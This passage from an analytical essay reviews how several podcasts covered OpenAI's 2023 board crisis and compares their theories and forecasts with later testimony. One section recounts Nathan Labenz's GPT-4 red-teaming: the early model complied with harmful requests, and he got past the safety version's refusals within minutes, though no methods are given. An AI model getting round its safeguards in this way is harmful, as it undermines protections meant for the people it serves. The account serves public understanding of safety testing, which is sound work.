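Reuters had not seen the letter, and The Verge soon reported that a source denied the board had ever received one. But the research was real, and OpenAI continued it under the name Strawberry and in September 2024 released o1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. Sacks was right that mathematical reasoning would matter, but there is no good evidence that the research led to Altman's firing. Sutskever's doubts about Altman were much older, and his memo was about how Altman treated executives.

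The hosts had less excuse for this theory than on the first weekend, because Lightcap and Shear had denied a safety motive almost two weeks before the episode. Ezra Klein also rejected it on the day All-In released the episode.

Palihapitiya was more careful, saying that nobody yet had a full account of why the board acted. He also vouched for D'Angelo, calling him "not an irrational, emotional person", and Sacks agreed that D'Angelo was very smart. Their praise is hard to reconcile with the idea that panic drove the firing, because D'Angelo had also voted for it. Sacks guessed that the directors had good reasons rooted in Sutskever's philosophy of AI safety, and said they should have written a manifesto.

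None of the four mentioned effective altruism (EA), although the theory of an EA-led coup had been circulating for two weeks. Sacks came closest when he referred to two directors "from nonprofits". Listeners therefore didn't hear a weak theory, but they also didn't hear why anyone might have wanted people with EA concerns on the board.

Sacks also suspected that there was no "smoking gun", which the later testimony supports, and he thought no board should dismiss a successful founder without one. Calacanis imagined a conversation in which the directors asked Altman to tell them about deals in advance, and Palihapitiya mentioned a performance improvement plan, a formal warning with targets. These suggestions would be sensible in an ordinary dispute, but they are less helpful when the complaint is that the chief executive tells the board things that aren't true, because the directors would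 have to rely on him to report his own progress. The directors could still have checked Sutskever's evidence with the people it concerned before voting.

### The case against nonprofit control

Calacanis had begun this argument on the night of the firing, when he called OpenAI a "Frankenstein corporate structure". He cited Firefox as a precedent. The nonprofit that owns the web browser earned hundreds of millions of dollars from a search deal with Google, and he guessed that its arrangement had cost tens of millions in legal bills over a decade. He advised founders to build a normal company, sell their shares and then give the money away. He also found it "absolutely bonkers" that Microsoft had invested $10 billion without getting a board seat.

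On All-In, Sacks argued that the firing showed the failure of OpenAI's "kill switch" idea, in which a board of "wise elders" with no financial interest would shut down AGI if it got out of control. OpenAI had used the need for such a switch to justify its complex structure. Sacks said the directors were incompetent whether they had good cause and didn't explain it or had no good cause at all. He said that people without a profit motive pursue other agendas, mostly political ones, rather than becoming noble. He cited Adam Smith's remark that we can rely on the butcher and the baker because they serve us out of self-interest. Calacanis added that a rising share price gets everyone working toward the same goal, and complained that the board had included no venture capitalists.

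Sacks's criticism of the board's competence was persuasive, but it falls well short of showing that nonprofit control cannot work. The directors lost because the staff and Microsoft could rebuild the company elsewhere, and a wiser board would have faced the same threat. In *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law, drew the opposite lesson from the same fact the investors had started from. She said the employees wanted Altman back because they all had an interest in the for-profit company, and hardly anyone was left to stand up for the charity. Investors see that shared interest as alignment, but someone who cares about the mission would see it as the problem the board was meant to solve.

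Smith's baker is also a poor model for a dangerous technology. A customer who gets bad bread can go to another shop, but an AI company may harm people who never bought anything from it while its buyers and shareholders remain content. Newton made a similar point in Platformer, writing that most people will never care what OpenAI was worth, only what it built and how it used it. *OpenAI investors’ race to reinstate Sam Altman makes tech expert Gary Marcus* (Mollman, 2023) reports that the investors' campaign to bring Altman back that weekend made Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, feel "sick to his stomach".

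### Predictions and outcomes

The hosts' forecasts were far better than their explanation of the crisis. All-In Predictions' *E155* (2025), an automatically generated scoreboard, rates most of the forecasts as correct, though some were too vague to be proved wrong.

Palihapitiya predicted that the $86 billion valuation would hold and that the tender offer would go through. He reasoned that the employees had brought Altman back partly to protect this sale, and would therefore see it through. Hard Fork's hosts had called the sale doomed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) reported on 17 February that OpenAI had completed the sale at that valuation, led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, after a delay caused by the firing. *The New York Times* put the valuation at "$80 billion or more", according to Reuters' *OpenAI valued at $80 billion after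 deal, NYT reports* (2024).

Sacks said Altman would consolidate his control within a few months, because he had proved that the staff would follow him. He described the hearts and declarations of love that employees posted on X as a velvet glove over an iron fist, and suspected that someone had organised them. Brockman has since confirmed that there was planning behind the threat to leave. He told Farnam Street that a backup company, "Phoenix", took shape at Altman's house the morning after the firing. When Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, D'Angelo was the only director who had opposed him still on it.

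Sacks went too far when he said that Altman would have "total control". Calacanis had asked whether Altman would turn OpenAI into a for-profit company and give the charity some of the equity. The restructuring of October 2025 did roughly that, and left the nonprofit with a stake that OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. By the following spring, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, the company was planning a huge stock-market flotation. Altman's control is probably strong in practice, but it is formally far from total because the nonprofit still oversees the business. Its four-member safety committee, which includes D'Angelo, can halt the release of a model, the lawyer Tyler Whitmer explained in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*. Whitmer doubted that the members would dare to do so under commercial pressure.

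Sacks also said, "The board can never fire Sam again." No board has fired Altman since, but that may be because the directors didn't want to rather than because they couldn't.

Palihapitiya thought the story was still in its second act, and expected the details to come out in "leak after leak". More details did emerge, but the most useful ones came from Toner speaking under her own name and from witnesses under oath, rather than from leaks. He also expected the incoming directors to talk, but Taylor instead defended Altman in public.

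Palihapitiya's most specific prediction was that someone would certainly sue over the board's duty to judge when OpenAI had reached AGI, and that the directors would be at the centre of the case. That judgment would limit Microsoft's rights to the technology. Musk did sue in early 2024, claiming that GPT-4 was already AGI and that the board had to say so. But according to Fortune (2026), the case that went to trial in 2026 was about whether Altman and Brockman had created and then violated a charitable trust. No court has yet ruled on the board's judgment of AGI. Palihapitiya had also called it a "masterstroke" that Altman was off the board and so escaped liability, but Musk's suit named Altman too, and Altman was back on the board within four months.

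Most of the successful forecasts needed only public facts: the value of the employees' shares, the number of signatures and Microsoft's offer. An investor who understood these could predict the board's defeat without knowing what Altman had told the directors. The same facts did not explain why the directors had stopped trusting him, and the hosts explained it with a news report that fit their idea of a technological breakthrough.

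### Altman on All-In, and Sacks in government

Calacanis had promised that Altman would come on the show "in the coming weeks". Altman appeared on 10 May 2024, more than five months later. The hosts asked him about the firing, his lack of equity and his deal-making. They could not ask him about Toner's examples, because she did not give her account until 18 days later.

In December 2024 Donald Trump chose Sacks as the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, and Fortune's *OpenAI’s nightmare* (2024) considered what the appointment might mean for OpenAI. A year later *The New York Times* reported on the AI investments he held while shaping federal policy, which The Newcomer Podcast's *OF COURSE, Trump’s AI Czar David Sacks Has ALSO Invested In AI* (2025) discussed as a possible "historic conflict of interest". Sacks replied in All-In Podcast's *OpenAI's Code Red, Sacks vs New York Times,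 New Poverty Line?* (2025) that he had divested significant assets. The same episode covered OpenAI's struggle against Google and Anthropic, so the panel discussing the company now included a government official responsible for AI policy.

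## The Cognitive Revolution, 80,000 Hours and Dwarkesh Patel: shows about AI itself

The hosts of podcasts about AI knew OpenAI's research much better than the investors did. But only The Cognitive Revolution recorded an episode about the crisis before the agreement on Altman's return. 80,000 Hours published its episode a month later, and Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Sutskever that spring, did not publish one.

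### Nathan Labenz and GPT-4

Nathan Labenz hosts The Cognitive Revolution with Erik Torenberg. He was chief executive of Waymark, a company that makes video advertisements with AI, until 2022, when he stepped down to work on its technology. He recorded his account of the crisis at noon Pacific time on Tuesday 21 November, hours before the two sides reached their agreement, and the show released it the next day. He spent most of the episode on a story from 2022 that he had never told in public.

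Labenz got access to GPT-4 in August 2022, more than six months before its release, because Waymark was an OpenAI customer that gave useful feedback. The staff who interviewed him about the model didn't seem to realise how strong it was. They asked whether it might help with office work, though he already preferred it to going to the doctor. He asked to join a safety review, and OpenAI put him on its red team, a group that tests a model for dangerous behaviour before release.

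The red team disappointed Labenz. In a written version of the story, *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, he estimated that it had about 30 members, only half took much part, and most had little skill in prompting a language model. He worked unpaid on the red team for 80 hours a week for two months. The first version of GPT-4 did whatever he asked, however harmful, because OpenAI had so far trained it only to satisfy the user. OpenAI then supplied a "safety" version that was supposed to refuse dangerous requests. He got around its refusals within minutes using simple methods, and OpenAI's staff said they could not reproduce the failures.

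He told OpenAI that he supported the launch of GPT-4, which he didn't think was too dangerous to release. But he was worried about its successors, because the models' abilities seemed to be growing faster than anyone's means of controlling them. The staff assured him that they had a plan for this but wouldn't describe it or say whether they had set any conditions for releasing GPT-4. He warned them that he would have to tell someone more senior.

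Friends in AI safety advised Labenz to go to OpenAI's board. The director he met had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 and heard it was quite good, but had not tried it. Labenz recalled the director saying, "I'm confident I could get access to it if I wanted to." This astonished Labenz, who had been using the model for two months as a customer. He urged the director to try it and find out whether OpenAI's safety measures were keeping up, and the director promised to look into it.

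Soon afterwards, the team running the project called Labenz to a video meeting and removed him for talking to outsiders. Another tester had reported him, apparently fearing that news of such a powerful model would speed up the race to build more. The director then wrote to Labenz that he had reportedly been "guilty of indiscretions" and that she would handle the matter internally. OpenAI had some reason to object, because he had described an unreleased model to several friends, but it had also given him almost nothing that might have eased his worries.

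### How OpenAI won back his trust

The second half of the story is much more favorable to OpenAI. The company launched ChatGPT that November with GPT-3.5, a weaker model than GPT-4. Labenz tried his old tests on the first day and found the safeguards far from perfect but much better than anything he had seen on the red team. He took this as a sign that OpenAI was testing its safety methods on a weaker model first. He was also glad to hear Altman say publicly that the worst case for AI was "lights out for all of us". In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a new Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It also joined other companies in promising the White House independent tests of their models. By August, Labenz found it hard to imagine a much better set of companies in the lead.

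Still, he complained that a harmful request he had reported in 2022 worked on every version of GPT-4 until the Turbo model of November 2023, and that Turbo still complied if he worded it less bluntly. He had kept quiet about this partly because he feared damaging Waymark's relationship with OpenAI, which featured Waymark on its website. If that business relationship affected his account, it probably made him gentler on OpenAI.

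Two of his reasons for trusting OpenAI look weaker now. The launch of ChatGPT reassured him, but the directors, by Toner's account, learned about it on Twitter. Both reactions were reasonable, because he was judging the safeguards and they were objecting to the lack of notice. Still, the launch shows that OpenAI could behave quite responsibly towards the public while telling its board too little. The promise of computing power looks even weaker, because Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the Superalignment team, told Patel in June 2024 that OpenAI had decided not to keep it.

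### What one meeting can show

Labenz thought his complaint had at most "planted a seed", and he never said that he had caused the firing. He admitted in the essay that he had no inside information about November 2023. He presented the meeting as the one time he seemed to have seen, indirectly, the kind of poor communication the board's statement might have referred to.

The meeting is suggestive but weak evidence for that. Labenz was describing a conversation more than a year old. He said his memory of it felt "tattooed" on his brain but might have become distorted because he had recalled it so often. He didn't name the director, and nobody else has publicly confirmed what was said. He also wasn't present when Altman spoke to the board, so he couldn't know whether Altman had played down GPT-4 or the director had not taken much interest. She had watched a demonstration and believed she could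 get access, so it isn't obvious that she was deceived. Labenz recognised this. He wrote that an OpenAI director who doesn't bother to try GPT-4 has herself to blame, but that Altman should have made clear how much attention the model needed.

The director may not have taken part in the firing. Labenz's essay refers to the director once as "her", and one of the three women on the board in late 2022, Shivon Zilis, left before the vote.

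After the meeting, the director took his concern to the company, which told her that he was not to be trusted, and she stopped talking to him. She may well have investigated properly afterward, but she was relying on OpenAI's staff to tell her whether a complaint about them had merit.

Better evidence about what the directors heard has since come out. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a later summary of the events, reports that Toner discovered OpenAI's safety committee had approved only one of the GPT-4 features that Altman had presented as approved. It also reports that Altman failed to tell the board about a test of GPT-4 that Microsoft had run in India without the committee's approval. The summary is secondhand, but unlike Labenz's story, both examples concern specific things that Altman told the directors or kept from them. They also fit Toner's public complaint that he gave the board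 inaccurate information about safety processes.

Labenz came closest to the later testimony in an aside. He wrote that OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo as a "preview", before it was quite finished, and that this might show what compromises Altman was willing to make in pre-launch review. He had no evidence that this had upset the board, and said he hated to speculate. But GPT-4 Turbo was almost certainly the model Murati discussed in her testimony about the safety review.

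Labenz was wrong about Sutskever. He thought the other directors had wanted Altman out for some time, and that they rushed because Sutskever had only just agreed and might change his mind. Sutskever's testimony suggests he had instead been waiting for a board that would agree with him. Labenz also doubted that Altman had lied outright, which was probably too generous given what Toner and Murati have since said.

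### Rob Wiblin's correction

80,000 Hours is a charity that grew out of effective altruism and advises people on careers that might do a lot of good. Rob Wiblin, its head of research, interviewed Labenz for its podcast on 27 November and published the first part on 22 December as episode 176. Wiblin thought Labenz had told the story so well that he replayed an hour of it. He warned listeners that if they stopped halfway, they would come away with the wrong idea of what Labenz thought of OpenAI.

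In a separate introduction recorded shortly before publication, Wiblin corrected the safety explanation more clearly than most podcasts had. He said that basically every party to the dispute denied it was about a specific disagreement over safety or strategy, such as one side wanting to speed up and the other to slow down. He thought people had assumed it was about safety, "the most natural and obvious lens lying about", because the dangers of AI were already a major topic that week and the people involved had provided so little reliable information.

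Wiblin then suggested a subtler possibility, that the board might have doubted whether OpenAI's leaders were treating their work with enough "seriousness, or soberness, or integrity". "Integrity" best fits the later evidence. He was guessing, and said he had not yet caught up with all the reporting, but his guess is consistent with the directors caring a great deal about safety and firing Altman because they did not trust him.

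He also said Labenz's explanation conflicted somewhat with the accounts of the journalists who had ruled out safety as a cause. The conflict was smaller than he thought, because Labenz had described a director who didn't know enough about a powerful model and its safeguards, which is a communication problem even though the subject was safety.

The month's delay mainly improved the episode's introduction. Wiblin called slowness a "perverse benefit" of podcasting because tempers had cooled by the time the episode came out, and its tone is calmer than that of the emergency episodes. But he already had the most important evidence when he recorded the interview. He said then that he was inclined to believe the denials, because a board worried about safety would have found plenty of sympathisers if it had said so. He grew more confident during the wait but learned little more about what Altman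 had done.

It also left the interview unchanged. On 27 November Labenz thought a recent research breakthrough was the most likely trigger for Sutskever. All-In would adopt this theory, known as the Q* theory, three days later. Both men stressed that they were speculating, and Labenz said he didn't like to spend much time on it. The introduction corrected a similar theory, but anyone who skipped it would have heard this weak one, more than two hours into the episode, without that correction.

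The Cognitive Revolution then rebroadcast the interview as *Nathan on The 80,000 Hours Podcast*, including the hour that had originally come from The Cognitive Revolution. People who followed both shows could hear the story about the director three times, which may have made it seem better supported than it was.

### The show's ties to the board

Wiblin had closer connections to the directors than any of the other hosts who discussed the firing that month. He had interviewed Toner for the podcast in 2019, and McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, the fiscal sponsor that provided 80,000 Hours' legal home. Wiblin disclosed both facts and said they had given him no inside knowledge of the firing, but he did so almost three hours into the episode, after he and Labenz had finished discussing the board's behaviour. He should have put the disclosure in the introduction.

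These ties could have led Wiblin to distort the account to protect Toner and McCauley, or to protect the AI safety movement from blame for a fiasco. There is little sign that he was protecting Toner and McCauley. He said the board's silence had baffled him from the start, and he and Labenz spent a long stretch of the interview praising OpenAI, even crediting Altman with refusing to use competition from China as an excuse to hurry. A wish to protect the movement is harder to rule out, since the news that the firing was not about safety was convenient for it. But the correction was right, and WilmerHale, working for a board with no reason to favour effective altruism, reached much the same conclusion.

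### The board's silence and the missing off button

Neither man could explain why the directors had said so little. Labenz suggested that they had seen themselves as the final authority, which they formally were, and hadn't realized how many people were watching. But he thought this could explain only the first day or so.

He then went through some theories he had heard about the board's silence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, blamed lawyers, who tend to say no when a client asks whether it is safe to speak. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, thought the directors might have lost confidence in Altman over many small things, and that such a case can sound so weak when stated that people prefer to say nothing. Another theory was that the board might have been trying not to draw attention to a new breakthrough. If so, it had failed badly, since people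 were talking about little else.

The first two have held up well, given the directors' fear of legal retaliation and Toner's testimony that there was no single cause. Labenz still thought the directors should have tried to make their case, and it is hard to disagree, given how badly silence worked. In his essay he rejected the label "cultists" that many people gave them. But he thought they had probably hurt the cause of AI safety, because they had lost the support of nearly all of OpenAI's staff without trying to persuade them and had turned part of the technology industry against it.

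Wiblin also read out part of a newspaper column in which Ezra Klein argued that "there is no off button", a point Klein would repeat to Roose and Newton a few days later. Klein added that making AI serve humanity is a job for governments. Wiblin agreed at first, saying that no internal body at an AI company could cause a meaningful delay if most of the staff wanted to carry on.

Later in the conversation he raised a good objection to this. The crisis showed only that the staff would not accept losing a popular chief executive without an explanation. The directors had never argued that anything should be switched off, so the crisis did not show how the staff would respond to a halt backed by evidence of danger. The objection limits Klein's conclusion and applies equally to Sacks's claim that the "kill switch" had failed.

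Labenz concluded instead that the employees had become the last check on OpenAI. He acknowledged that they also had money at stake in the planned share sale. But he thought that even 5% of them, about 35 people, could force the world to pay attention if they said publicly that something was wrong and were willing to resign over it. They could only do this if they knew what the company was building. He therefore had doubts about Anthropic's practice of restricting its most sensitive research to those who need it, although he understood that it protects against spies.

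He may have been too optimistic about the staff. Employees who speak up one at a time are much easier to remove than 35 who speak up together, as Labenz knew from his time on the red team.

### Dwarkesh Patel

Dwarkesh Patel publishes long interviews, mostly with historians, economists and AI researchers. In November and December 2023, he released no episode about the board crisis. The *Dwarkesh Podcast* listing dates his interview with Dominic Cummings, a former adviser to the British prime minister, to 15 November, two days before the firing. For the rest of the year, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Sitemap* (2023) lists only interviews with the historian Andrew Roberts and the writer Jung Chang, a competition for video clips, and an essay on whether AI will keep improving as models grow.

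Patel had the contacts to cover the crisis. He had interviewed Sutskever at OpenAI's offices in March 2023 and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in August. In January he had asked Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, whether he regretted the foundation's $30 million grant to OpenAI. But Patel spends a long time preparing for each guest, which doesn't suit breaking news. The benefit was that his listeners heard no bad theories from him that month.

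The crisis came up in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), released on 4 June 2024, a week after Toner gave her account. OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner, a friend of Patel's, that spring. He said he had not signed the employees' letter of November 2023, "despite pressure to do so". Patel said about eight people had refused, and Aschenbrenner replied only that there were not many. He thought the two most senior were Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher, and Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with Sutskever. Both had left OpenAI by the time the episode was released.

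Aschenbrenner said that by the Monday it was "probably appropriate for the board to resign", because the directors had lost too much of the staff's trust. He objected that the letter did not call for an independent board. The pressure he described is a reason to be careful with the 700 signatures, which many listeners took as a simple vote of confidence in Altman. But he is one person with a grievance, and he did not claim that most of his colleagues had signed unwillingly.

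He also described going to the board himself. In 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its models. After a serious security incident, he sent it to a couple of directors, who apparently pressed the company's leaders about it. The personnel department then gave him a formal warning. He said that when OpenAI fired him, he was told the memo was the reason he was being dismissed rather than warned again. A lawyer had also questioned him about his loyalty to the company and about "what I was up to during the OpenAI board events".

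OpenAI gave employees a different reason, saying that Aschenbrenner had leaked confidential information. He acknowledged sharing a planning document with three outside researchers, which he said was normal practice. Patel thought it odd that the company would treat a memo to its own board almost like a leak to an outsider, since the board needed such information to judge whether OpenAI was keeping to its mission. Aschenbrenner corrected him, saying that the leak allegation concerned only the planning document and that the memo was a separate complaint.

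Like Labenz, Aschenbrenner took a concern about safety or security straight to a director, and both men said the company punished them for going outside the usual channels. Two accounts from people OpenAI had removed can't establish that it had a policy of doing this, and the Dwarkesh Podcast interview doesn't make clear whether Aschenbrenner's memo reached the directors who later fired Altman or their successors. Neither man could say what Altman had personally told the board. But if employees and testers had good reason to fear approaching the directors, the board would have depended even more on what Altman chose to tell it.

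Sutskever returned to Patel's show on 25 November 2025, less than two months after his deposition. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) mentions his part in the firing when introducing him, then turns to his view that AI research was entering a period when new ideas would matter more than larger models. His answers to Musk's lawyers in the deposition explain far more about why he voted to remove Altman.
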